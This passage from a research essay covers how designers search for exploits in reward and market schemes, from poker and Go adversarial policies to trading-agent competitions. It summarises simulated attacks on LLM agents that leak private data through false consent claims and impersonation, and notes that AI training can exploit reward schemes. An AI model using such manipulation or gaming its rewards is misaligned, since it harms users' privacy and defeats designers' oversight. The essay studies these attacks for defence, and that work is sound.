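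Schvartzman and Wellman (2009) studied the continuous double auction, where trades can happen at any time, using what was essentially a double oracle search with reinforcement learning as the oracle. Wellman and colleagues report that in several trading games, genetic search and reinforcement learning both produced strategies that outperformed the earlier hand-written ones. This is good evidence that experts' lists leave out profitable strategies, but weaker evidence about exploits, since better bidding need not harm the market.

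### Language models that write strategies

A trained neural network may exploit a scheme without anyone knowing how, which makes the scheme hard to repair. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces PSRO's reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each new strategy as a commented program. An earlier system, LLM-PSRO (Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), sampled several programs and kept the best. Hennes and colleagues instead give the model feedback on how its program scores against the current opponents, which it uses to revise the program. The model also receives the rules of the game and either the opponents' code or a summary of it. In the most elaborate version, an evolutionary system called AlphaEvolve runs many lines of revision in parallel.

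They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 43 programs from past competitions as outside opponents. After 20 rounds of search, the AlphaEvolve version lost an average of 25 points per match to whichever of the 43 did best against it. The reinforcement-learning version of PSRO lost 423. A language model that received no information about its opponents lost 614, although it won comfortably on average. So a good average score against a varied field can hide a large weakness. Two older learning methods did better than the AlphaEvolve version on this measure, with worst losses of 9 and 16 points.

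In a simplified form of poker, better search produced stronger programs. Programs that the model wrote in a single attempt lost an average of 19.6 per match to a near-optimal opponent. Simple revision cut the average loss to 9.8, and AlphaEvolve cut it to 4.4. PSRO with reinforcement learning lost 58.4. The best program was also easy to understand. It estimates how often the opponent folds, and its code shows why it bluffs constantly against an opponent that always folds.

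These results are encouraging for testing schemes, but both games are small, and people have written a lot about rock-paper-scissors. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably knew some strategies from its training data, though it still had to respond to a particular set of opponents. The model would have less to draw on with a new reward scheme. The researchers also leave open whether the method would work in games where players observe far more.

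Other systems use different tests for a new strategy. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) has a language model rewrite a program until it wins more than 60% of its games against a stored pool. A program could meet that standard and still lose badly to one member of the pool. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies social dilemmas, games where what is good for one agent may be bad for the group. All the agents run the same program, which the model rewrites after each evaluation. Applied to the checkers, this search would compare 0.62 for a population of honest checkers with 1 for a population that goes by length, and would probably find the exploit that double oracle misses. But it could overlook a strategy that succeeds only when everyone else behaves differently, such as free-riding on honest partners.

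### Alternating attack and defence

The search can also cover instructions in plain English. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) simulates three language-model agents that use mock email, messaging and note-taking applications. The first agent shares sensitive information with the second, the defender, and the third, the attacker, tries to get it. A stronger model reads these conversations and rewrites the attacker's instructions to extract more. It then rewrites the defender's instructions to prevent this, and the cycle repeats.

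Zhang and Yang score each run by how quickly information leaks. A run scores 100% if everything leaks in the defender's first action and 0% if nothing leaks. An item that leaks in the second action counts for 37%, so the scores are lower than the share of runs with a leak. They searched for attacks on five scenarios in which little had leaked at first, then adapted those attacks to 100 others.

| Attack | Defence | Five search scenarios | 100 other scenarios |
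|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General privacy instructions | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| False claims of consent, invented urgency | General privacy instructions | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| False claims of consent, invented urgency | Confirm consent with the person concerned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonating the person concerned | Confirm consent with the person concerned | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Impersonating the person concerned | Verify the sender's identity at each step | 7.1% | 2.9% |

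A designer who stopped after the first repair would have reported a score of 2.5%, but another round of search could raise it to 42.2%. The attacker sent the false consent from its own account, a crude impersonation that Zhang and Yang think would never fool a person. Someone imagining human attackers and victims might not have tested it. The impersonation also worked outside the simulator, succeeding in three of five attempts in a small trial where GPT-5.1 operated a real email account through a browser.

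A stronger attacker alone made little difference. With the basic instructions, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the attacker raised the score on the 100 scenarios from 31.2% to 33.0%, while the same change on the defender's side cut it to 16.5%. The gains came from searching. Thirty parallel searches found more than a single search did, but their progress levelled off unless they shared discoveries. Sharing at every step worked less well than sharing only when a search set a new record, apparently because the searches converged on the same idea. Using a weaker model for the rewriting produced less severe attacks.

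The table probably understates how well the impersonation attack carries over to new scenarios. The 17.6% comes from a model that adapted the attack using the original versions as examples. When Zhang and Yang also told it which adaptations had worked best, the score rose to 32.4%, against 4.9% with the final defence. The defences transferred less well between models. GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, still scored 16.1% with the final defence, perhaps because it could not follow the detailed instructions.

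Liu and colleagues, whose simulated institutions also patch their rules, suggest that regulators could search draft laws for loopholes before enacting them. Regulators would need to keep the old attacks and test every new draft against all of them. Zhang and Yang's procedure, like self-play, searches against only the latest opponent, so a new defence could let an old attack work again. Zhang and Yang stopped after the second defence because they had trouble finding a third attack that leaked more.

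## How much a failed search proves

Zhang and Yang's trouble finding a third attack doesn't prove that none exists. One profitable strategy is enough to prove that participants have a reason to deviate from the intended behaviour, but proving that they have no such reason requires ruling out every strategy, including those nobody has tried.

The gain from any strategy that a search finds is a lower bound on regret. In the checker scheme that gives no reward for unvarying labels, a designer who tries only marking the longest 30% of answers "faulty" finds no regret for two honest checkers. Marking the longest 1% shows a regret of at least 0.037, and glancing at a surface feature that gives the right label 75% of the time raises that bound to 0.08. Better searches raise the lower bound, but an upper bound requires a proof that no strategy gains more than a certain amount.

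### NashConv

Researchers often add up the participants' regrets to get a single number called NashConv. In the original checker scheme, each of two honest checkers could gain 0.04 by turning lazy, so the NashConv is 0.08. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) call it the ideal measure of whether trained bidders have reached an equilibrium. A NashConv of zero means they have. If it is positive, no bidder can gain more than that amount by changing only its own strategy.

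To compute NashConv exactly, the analyst must find a true best response for each participant by searching through everything that participant could do. In an auction with ten rounds and ten possible bids per round, a single bidder has ten billion possible sequences of bids. d'Eon and colleagues say that checking this regularly during training is feasible only in the smallest games, though the calculation is much easier when every bidder's strategy is deterministic. When exact calculation is infeasible, analysts train a new agent against the others' fixed strategies, or try a short list of alternatives, and add up the gains. The result is a lower bound on NashConv, so a low figure may only mean that the new agents learned badly.

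In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example of what they call the false precision problem. If an analyst simulates an auction in which bidders may only bid zero, the program immediately finds an equilibrium with a regret of exactly zero, because it has no other bid to try.

### Upper bounds for auctions

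Some auctions do have upper bounds on the gain from lying. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) studies schemes in which participants report private information, such as what an item is worth to them, and estimates the most that anyone could gain by lying while everyone else is truthful. For example, suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid values the item at 1 and has one truthful rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bidding 1 earns nothing, while bidding 0.5 earns 0.25 on average. No bidder in this auction can gain more than that by lying, so economists would call the auction 0.25-incentive compatible.

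The method doesn't require the designer to know how values are distributed, only to have N samples of the other participants' values. The designer lays a grid over the possible true values and reports, averages the gain from each lie over the samples, and takes the largest. A more profitable lie could lie between two grid points, especially since payoffs in an auction jump when a bid overtakes a rival's. Balcan and colleagues prove a limit on how much the grid can miss. With probability at least 1 − 2δ:

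largest true gain ≤ largest gain on the grid + 4Lw + 8k/N + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N))

The first two added terms cover the gaps in the grid. In them, w is the grid spacing, L is the steepest slope of the payoffs between jumps, and k is the largest number of samples whose payoffs jump within a distance w of the same point. The other two terms cover sampling error. In those, n is the number of participants and d measures how complicated the payoff functions are. For the auction above, d is 2, and at 95% confidence the sampling terms come to about 0.155 with 10,000 samples and 0.018 with a million.

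The guarantee requires participants' values to be independent, and the grid works well only if those values are not too concentrated. Otherwise, the jumps would cluster between two grid points. When two bidders compete for bundles of items, the error bound grows about ninefold with each extra item, so the designer needs about 81 times as many samples to keep the same bound. The guarantee also assumes everyone else is truthful, so a good result can't rule out a second, bad equilibrium like that of the two lazy checkers.

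Bosshard and colleagues bound the regret of any proposed equilibrium in an auction for bundles, even though values and bids can be any number in a range. Their search for an equilibrium can simplify the bidders' strategies to any degree, but a separate verification step compares the result with every possible bid.

The proof is simple when each bidder wants only one bundle. A fixed bid gives a bidder a fixed chance of winning and a fixed average payment, so its payoff rises in a straight line with its value. The best achievable payoff at each value is the highest of these lines, so between two neighbouring grid values it never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. If the proposed strategy uses the same bid throughout that interval, its payoff is also a straight line. The gap between the best achievable payoff and the strategy's payoff is then largest at one of the two grid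 values, so the analyst only needs to check those values.

For instance, suppose the rival in the earlier auction bids half its value, and a bidder rounds its own value down to the nearest 0.1 and bids half of that. Checking the ends of the ten intervals shows that, whatever its value, the bidder earns at most 0.005 less than it would with the best bid.

This proof also assumes that values are independent and bounded, and that payoffs are linear in value. Half of the 16 small auctions that Bosshard and colleagues tested had correlated values. For those, they took the largest regret they found on a dense grid, which is again only a lower bound. Even the upper bound relies on a numerical search for the best bid at each grid value, and that search could in principle miss it. In practice, the two kinds of estimate came very close with enough computing time. The largest auction they solved had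 eight goods and six bidders.

### Why free text is harder

Neither method carries over easily to agents that write arguments or reports in ordinary language. Both rely on a grid of numbers and on knowing how payoffs behave between its points, but sentences have no such order. Adding the word "not" can reverse a judge's verdict, and there is no halfway point to check. The participants' independence is also doubtful when they are copies of the same model.

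The main obstacle is the search, not the amount of data. Suppose the only possible exploit were to add the same passage of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) to every answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such passages. By a standard statistical bound, about 217,000 test cases would be enough to estimate every passage's payoff to within 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. But someone would have to try every passage on those cases. Unless designers can prove something from the rules themselves, as Li and colleagues did for one form of debate, they can get only lower bounds on the best exploit's payoff.

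### Poker programs that lost more than by folding

Games provide good evidence of how much a lower bound can miss, because researchers can compare weak tests with stronger ones. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ possible states. Visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states per second, so researchers mostly judged programs by tournaments. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) grouped states that look the same to an outside observer and reused calculations within each group. This let them compute exact best responses to more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time in total.

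Poker strategies with a better worst case didn't always do better in a tournament. The reverse problem, that a strategy can beat strong opponents and still be exploitable, matters more for testing schemes. The poker program Polaris beat professional players in 2008, but it loses roughly a quarter of a big bet (the larger of the two fixed bet sizes) per game to its worst-case opponent.

No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, is far too large for an exact calculation of how much the best opponent could win against a poker program. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a substitute called local best response, which takes far less computation. It uses the program's strategy to infer from each bet which cards the program probably holds, then chooses the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again.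 Since this is a legal way to play, its winnings are a lower bound on what the best opponent could win.

Matches between the top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). But tests of four competition programs, including that year's second- and third-place finishers, showed that each could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75.

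Lisý and Bowling also tried their method on a program with a known weakness. The program calls every bet, whatever its cards, so it loses about 50 big blinds per hand against the best opponent.

| What local best response could do | Winnings per hand (big blinds) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, from the first round | 34 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, from the third round | 49 |

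The method scores low in the middle row because it bets everything as soon as it is more likely than not to win, when it would do better to wait for more cards. The same flaw reduced its winnings against real programs. Against one of them, it won 0.6 big blinds per hand when it had 56 bet sizes available from the first round, and 5.1 when it waited until the third round to bet.

In one case, the test's first result made a program seem very hard to beat when it wasn't. The program used complete information about the cards but planned for only a few bet sizes. Restricted to those sizes, local best response lost 0.536 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response would have won 0.09. Local best response won 2.4 per hand when it could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

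### Go programs that lost to a bad player

For games too large to calculate exploitability exactly, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues proposed in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) to train an opponent with search and reinforcement learning and use its winnings as the estimate. Their opponent learned to beat a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, at Go.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its weights. The first one tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

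The researchers then repaired KataGo by blocking early passing, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. But they trained a second adversary, which won by a different method. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or so before the capture. This adversary won 95.7% of games against the repaired program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than the best humans. Against the original program, it still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

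The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 109 times as many as the first. A team that stopped searching after using ten times the first adversary's training compute might well have declared the repaired program safe.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the second adversary then won none of its 50 games against one of the new versions. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

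| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new exploit, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for nothing. The other exploits in the table were all variants of the ring attack. To a human, these variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

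The nine rounds also show how misleading a failed attack can be. In three of them the attacker did rather poorly, so the defended program looked robust, but the final attacker beat all three programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training and that the programs were no safer than the last one. The separately trained attacker in the table also got stuck. After 1,401 GPU-days it won only 4% of games when the final program examined 4,096 positions per move. Anyone relying on that attacker alone would have thought that looking further ahead solved the problem.

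Results since 2025 follow a similar pattern outside Go. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but an attacker trained from scratch then found a new weakness. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), new attacks also defeated earlier defences during eight rounds of attack and defence in simulated driving and humanoid robotics, though each domain was run only once.

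For language models, the choice of attacker can change which defence looks better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model to resist harmful requests by having it play against an attacker model. This attacker later succeeded against the defended model 11.3% of the time, and an established attack called GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time. The same two attacks succeeded against a rival defence 40.9% and 23.4% of the time. The new defence therefore looks far safer than its rival when tested with the trained attacker, but slightly worse when tested with GCG.

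### What a failed search should report

"We found no exploit" is of little use unless the testers say how hard they looked. They should state how much computing power they used, how many separate searches they ran, and whether the searches were still improving when they stopped. It also helps to compare the search effort with the effort of training the system under test, as in the Go studies. Compute is only a rough guide because a better method may need much less of it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that trains no attacker and instead searches for situations in which a game-playing program blunders.

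A report of a failed search should also say how strong the agents were and what they could do. When local best response could only fold or call, it won nothing from the always-calling program, and more computing would not have changed that. For a debate scheme, the report should say which models played the debaters, whether they could see the judge's instructions, and whether the testers had trained them to win or only asked them to.

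Planting known weaknesses tests whether the whole procedure works. If a search misses most of them, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. Finding them all is encouraging but not conclusive, because a search that finds 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of weaknesses, at 95% confidence. Getting that figure below 5% takes about 60 successes in a row. These figures apply only to weaknesses that resemble the planted ones. For example, planting passing tricks in KataGo would have revealed little about whether a search could find its weakness to rings of stones.

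### If testers can't find it, will anyone else?

One reply is that an exploit has to be found before anyone can use it. If a determined search finds none, ordinary participants probably won't find one either, and designers can tolerate weaknesses that nobody discovers.

The Go case partly supports this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited either weakness before they did. KataGo's own training, more than 15,000 GPU-days of playing against itself, had not removed the weaknesses. The defences did help somewhat, since new attackers generally needed more computing power or won less often.

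But the ring attack was much easier to use than to find. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs. The difficulty of finding an exploit therefore protects a scheme only until someone finds it and tells others.

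How hard an exploit is to find also depends on who is looking. In self-play, both sides had the same blind spot, so neither learned to punish it. An adversary trained specifically to beat KataGo found the ring attack with about a seventh of the computing power used for self-play. A test that finds no exploit is therefore reassuring if participants will search in much the same way as the testers did, and no harder. That assumption is doubtful for AI reward schemes, because the training run is itself a search for whatever scores well. It will often be far larger than the test that preceded it, and it reinforces any exploit it finds.

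## Exploits found and missed in trading-agent competitions

Designers can also leave the search for exploits to outsiders by publishing the rules and inviting independent teams to write agents that compete under them. The Trading Agent Competition, a research tournament that began in 2000, did this for simulated markets. It added a supply-chain game in 2003. Entrants were using a serious exploit by the first qualifying round, and the organisers had to redesign the game twice to remove it. What happened is easy to reconstruct because the game server recorded every action and the logs were released.

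### Six computer makers

Six agents compete, each running a company that assembles personal computers. A game lasts 220 simulated days, and an agent has 15 seconds to make each day's decisions. Each agent buys processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembles them into 16 models of computer, and bids for customers' orders, which go to the lowest bidder. Demand drifts at random and can differ as much as fourfold between games. The agent with the most profit wins, and leftover stock is worth nothing.

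The full game is too large to write out and solve. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, calculates that even on a day with few customer requests, an agent can bid on them in more than 10³⁰⁰ ways.

*Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) explains that the game was meant to encourage research on companies that adapt to changing conditions while trading in several markets at once. A strategy that profited by making adaptation irrelevant would therefore be an exploit, even though it broke no rule.

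### The first-day rush

In 2003, suppliers set their prices by a formula:

price = base price × (1 − ½ × uncommitted capacity ÷ total capacity)

Capacity here means everything the supplier can produce between the request and the delivery date. On the first day suppliers had no orders, so every component cost half its base price, the lowest it could be. Once other agents had taken half the capacity, the same component cost 75% of its base price. The most that customers would pay for a computer ranged from 75% to 125% of the combined base price of its parts, so parts bought at half their base price should have been profitable unless agents flooded the market.

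But if all six agents ordered most of a year's parts on the first day, they flooded the market. They had to order before they knew how many computers customers would want. When demand was weak, they had already committed to the parts, so little stopped them from cutting computer prices below cost. Huge orders also left some agents without a key component until well into the year.

The University of Michigan team foresaw this when they read the rules. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* (Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues) reports that the team didn't let its own agent, Deep Maize, buy heavily on the first day of the preliminary rounds, because it didn't want to encourage the others. But TacTex, the University of Texas agent, asked each supplier for 8,000 of each component in its first qualifying game. Over the following month more agents took up the strategy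 anyway, and their orders grew. Nobody mentioned it on the competition's message boards. By the last preliminary round, all nine agents that ranked above Deep Maize were using it.

### Blocking the suppliers

The Michigan team decided it could stop the rush only by blocking other agents' requests. When a supplier could not meet a request in time, it offered a smaller quantity on the requested date, the full quantity later, or both, and reserved that capacity until the buyer replied the next day. The team's agent, Deep Maize, asked every supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30. Suppliers could make about 500 a day, so the full order would have taken 170 days. Any agent whose request was considered after this one could get almost nothing before about day 172. The next day Deep Maize accepted the partial delivery, at most 14,000 units, and turned down the rest. The Australian bidder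 who withdrew its winning bids one by one had also made offers it didn't mean to honour.

The game's designers had foreseen oversized requests and tried to deter them with a reputation rule, under which an agent that refused a supplier's offers lost priority with that supplier. But the penalty applied only from the second day, and most rivals did their important buying on the first.

The team had no chance to test the strategy against other teams' agents before first using it in the second round of semi-finals. Halfway through the first game, someone asked in the chatroom "why we can't get hard disks?" Agents in that heat ordered an average of 27,377 units of each component from each supplier as a result of their first-day requests, compared with 70,744 in the heat without Deep Maize. Agents made an average profit of $7.02 million in the heat with blocking and lost an average of $17.51 million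 in the other heat.

The two heats had different line-ups, so they aren't strictly comparable. Across all the semi-finals and finals, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million in games with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million in games without it, a difference that was only marginally significant. After adjusting for customer demand, the figures were a profit of $5.20 million and a loss of $1.41 million. Blocking helped when demand was low and seems to have hurt when demand was very high, as one would expect, since it keeps agents from stocking up. In the final, Deep Maize came second to McGill University's RedAgent, which bought parts throughout the game and so had less to lose from blocking.

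### What the payoff table explained

After the tournament, Estelle and colleagues used the empirical game-theoretic methods described earlier to find out why blocking had helped everyone. They made two versions of Deep Maize that differed only in their first-day buying. The aggressive version placed huge orders, and the ordinary one treated the first day like any other. They ran at least 30 games for each combination, with and without a blocking agent.

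| | No blocker | One blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each aggressive agent on total profit | −$20.9M | Not significant |
| Chance of being aggressive in a symmetric equilibrium | 82% | 3% or 99% |
| Average profit in that equilibrium | −$9.59M | $5.92M or $7.01M |
| Largest regret when all play the same mixture | $10.6M | $0.97M |

Without a blocker, the only equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one strategy has four aggressive agents and two ordinary ones. With a blocker, an agent's choice of strategy hardly matters. Even in the equilibrium where nearly all agents are aggressive, they make money, presumably because most of their first-day orders fail.

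The researchers then let agents choose blocking as a third strategy. In the symmetric equilibrium they found, agents blocked 58% of the time. In every equilibrium where each agent stuck to one strategy, between one and three agents blocked. So blocking was worth doing for Deep Maize's own profit, regardless of whether it helped the other agents.

The analysis without a blocker omits an obvious strategy, which is to do nothing. An agent that never bought or sold anything would finish with zero, which beats the equilibrium's average loss of $9.59 million. Including this strategy raises the equilibrium's regret from zero to at least $9.59 million, so it isn't an equilibrium of the full game. The payoff table explains well why teams joined the rush, but it is poor at predicting where the rush would have ended.

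### The repair that failed

The organisers considered first-day buying a design flaw. For 2004 they changed how suppliers set prices, split the customers into separate market segments, and charged agents for storing components and computers. Agents still bought heavily on the first day of the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage cost fivefold for the remaining rounds. Even so, *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* (Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman) found that first-day orders in games without blocking were 14% higher than in 2003.

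Part of the reason is probably that storage costs applied only to stock, so an agent could order parts on the first day for delivery months later and pay nothing for storage until they arrived.

The new pricing rule made Deep Maize's form of blocking unattractive, because partial deliveries were now very expensive. But in the final round, the agent FreeAgent used another form. It bought processors on the first day, like most of its rivals, and sent blocking requests only for the other parts. Processors account for about half the cost of a computer's components, so FreeAgent got the expensive part cheaply and disrupted everyone's supply of the rest, but it had to buy its own motherboards, memory and disks later at high prices. The table gives prices as a share of the base price.

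| Finalist | Average profit | Paid for parts other than processors | Selling price of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAgent | $10.28M | 88% | 90% |
| Mr.UMBC | $8.65M | 71% | 83% |
| UMTac-04 | $6.52M | 61% | 74% |
| Botticelli | $0.44M | 70% | 81% |
| Deep Maize | −$5.12M | 65% | 92% |
| SouthamptonSCM | −$10.41M | 71% | 85% |

As a backup, Mr.UMBC, UMTac-04 and SouthamptonSCM placed large orders again on the second day, when suppliers still had most of their capacity free. Botticelli turned down the offers it received on the first day and barely traded until late in the game. Deep Maize, whose team had introduced blocking a year earlier, bought the missing parts in small batches and was probably too selective about price. It ended the average game with more than 12,000 unsold processors.

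FreeAgent beat the two runners-up mainly because it sold its computers for more. Blocking only partly explains its win, since both runners-up recovered from it in a day. The blocking mainly hurt two lower-ranked agents, Deep Maize and SouthamptonSCM, which held large stocks of parts they couldn't combine into computers and would have done better by not playing.

### Would any storage cost have worked?

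Kiekintveld and colleagues went back to the storage cost after the tournament. They treated the organisers as making the first move in a larger game. The organisers choose a setting θ, the agents see it and play the game it creates, and the organisers judge θ by the result:

choose θ to maximise W(s*(θ), θ)

Here s*(θ) is an equilibrium of the agents' game under setting θ, and W measures how well it serves the organisers' purpose. If a setting has several equilibria, W takes the value of the worst one. θ was the storage cost, and a setting passed only if total first-day buying stayed below a limit in every equilibrium. This test is stricter than checking whether good behaviour is an equilibrium. The spot-checked checker scheme would have passed the weaker test.

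An agent's strategy was a single number, from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.3, that multiplied Deep Maize's usual first-day order. If the six agents' multipliers added up to 3, the agents would take about a third of everything the suppliers could make during the game. The researchers tested storage costs of 0%, 50%, 100%, 150% and 200% a year. Each storage cost had 462 possible combinations of multipliers, too many to test them all, and the 2,670 games the researchers ran over six months covered about a tenth of the combinations.

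They therefore estimated the equilibria in two ways. First, they fitted curves to the payoffs of ten random combinations at each cost and solved the fitted game. Second, they ran a search that repeatedly tested switches from the most stable combination found so far, and reported the range of combinations in which no tested switch gained more than $2.5 million. The search could not rule out other equilibria among the combinations it never reached, but the two methods gave similar results, which was reassuring.

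Higher storage costs reduced first-day buying. But at a storage cost of 100%, the average in the 2004 tournament, the estimated total was still between 3 and 4.5, or a third to a half of all capacity. The teams actually bought somewhat more, so the simulation predicted the direction correctly but slightly underestimated the problem, perhaps because it varied only one feature of one team's agent.

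The researchers then looked for a cost that would bring the total below 2, which they considered a lenient target. Fitting a straight line to the search results gave 320%. In simulations at that cost, the estimated total was 2.7 to 3.3, hardly lower than at 200%, and agents almost always lost money. *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) concludes that no reasonable setting would have been likely to work. It also shows that, under certain conditions, this kind of estimate converges on the best setting as the data grow.

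That conclusion concerns only one adjustable number. It shows that the organisers were adjusting the wrong rule, not that no rule could have prevented first-day buying. The wrong prediction at 320% also shows the risk of predicting outcomes for settings nobody has simulated. Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, Gatchel and Wellman (2026) trained models to predict payoffs across a range of rules in a simulated auction for search advertisements. A model that took account of each participant's private information extrapolated better than one that averaged over it.

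The storage-cost study came after the rule change it assessed. It was probably too late for the next change as well, because the organisers published the 2005 rules in 2004 and the simulations took half a year. Computing time would be much less of an obstacle now. At seven processor-hours a game, the whole study would need roughly 19,000 processor-hours, which is less than a day on a thousand processors.

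A study like this could have warned the organisers in early 2004 that their repair would fail. By then first-day buying was well known, and Deep Maize was available to simulate it. The method is much less likely to have found the original exploit in 2002, because someone would first have had to think of making first-day orders a variable.

### The second redesign

The organisers made larger changes to the suppliers' behaviour for 2005. In the revised game, as Collins and colleagues describe it, suppliers hold back about half of their future capacity for later business, which makes it very hard to corner the market in any component. Agents that turn down too many offers get worse prices and fewer parts, and every order requires a 10% down payment. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) judged in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that first-day buying had become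 far less important.

After seeing many games played by agents from 75 teams, Collins and colleagues think the opportunities for manipulation that could subvert the game's purpose are gone. This is better evidence than one failed search by the designers, since many independent teams had a reason to look for exploits. But those teams were trying to win, so they could have missed an exploit that didn't help them win.

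Smaller manipulations remained possible. Agents could see only the highest and lowest prices at which each model of computer had sold, so one agent could make a few offers far below the going rate to mislead its rivals' price forecasts and push prices down at little cost to itself. The organisers knew about this and tolerated it because they wanted agents to behave strategically.

### Champions that equilibrium analysis ranked low

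Designers might also take a tournament's winner as a sign of which behaviour their rules reward. Jordan and colleagues tested whether that works. Many teams had released working copies of their agents, so the researchers could play line-ups that the tournament had never tried. They built a payoff table for six of the 2005 agents from 2,110 games. They assigned strategies to pairs of agents, which cut the number of combinations from 462 to 56.

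TacTex won the 2005 final with an average profit of $4.74 million, but in the equilibrium the researchers found, agents choose it only 11% of the time. They choose PhantAgent 40% of the time, although it was eliminated in its semi-final with an average loss of $6.64 million. They choose Mertacor, which came third in the final, 38% of the time. In 30 of the 35 combinations without Mertacor, the most profitable switch any agent could make was to Mertacor.

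The two rankings agreed more closely in 2006. The equilibrium included TacTex and PhantAgent, which had come first and second, and the semi-final version of Deep Maize. The Michigan team had replaced that version before the final, but the replacement did worse in the simulations.

The researchers also compared agents from both years. For each of eleven agents, they calculated how much a player would lose by switching to that agent from the 2006 equilibrium. The table shows eight of the eleven.

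| Agent | Average profit in its final | Change in profit from switching to it |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex 2006 | $5.85M | 0 |
| PhantAgent 2006 | $4.14M | 0 |
| Deep Maize 2006, semi-final version | Did not play | 0 |
| Mertacor 2005 | $0.55M | −$0.57M |
| Deep Maize 2006, final version | $3.58M | −$0.95M |
| PhantAgent 2005 | Did not qualify | −$1.51M |
| Deep Maize 2005 | −$0.22M | −$3.18M |
| TacTex 2005 | $4.74M | −$5.96M |

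TacTex, the 2005 champion, came last of all eleven agents, but this result may understate its strength. In the tournament, it learned from one game to the next, which the released copy could not do. The 2005 agents were also playing under slightly different rules from those their teams had designed them for.

A more general problem is that every strategy in a simulated line-up appeared at least twice, whereas each team entered one agent in the tournament. Every agent did badly against copies of itself, perhaps because copies try to buy the same parts on the same days. The equilibrium ranking therefore favours agents that do relatively well against their own copies. That may be the wrong test for a market of rival companies, but it would be closer to the right one for a scheme in which many copies of one AI model take part.

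The evidence that agents improved from 2005 to 2006 is stronger. Under the 2005 rules, each of the three best 2006 agents would have earned between $4.2 million and $5.3 million more than the agents in an equilibrium of leading 2005 strategies. Regardless of TacTex's true position, PhantAgent's results suggest that anyone who studied only the 2005 finalists would have missed a strategy that the rules favoured.

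### Prizes, secrets and practice rounds

Kiekintveld thinks the main attraction of tournaments is their realism, since a varied set of teams may bring strategies that the designers never anticipated, as happened in the supply-chain game. Teams in that game also spent months on their agents because they wanted to promote them, and few designers could pay for that much outside work.

However, he points out that tournaments consist of few games, that some of their results aren't statistically significant, and that most possible combinations of agents never play each other. A tournament also shows only one way that play could have developed. If TacTex had not ordered so much so early, the others might have taken longer to catch on, and the 2003 final might have looked quite different.

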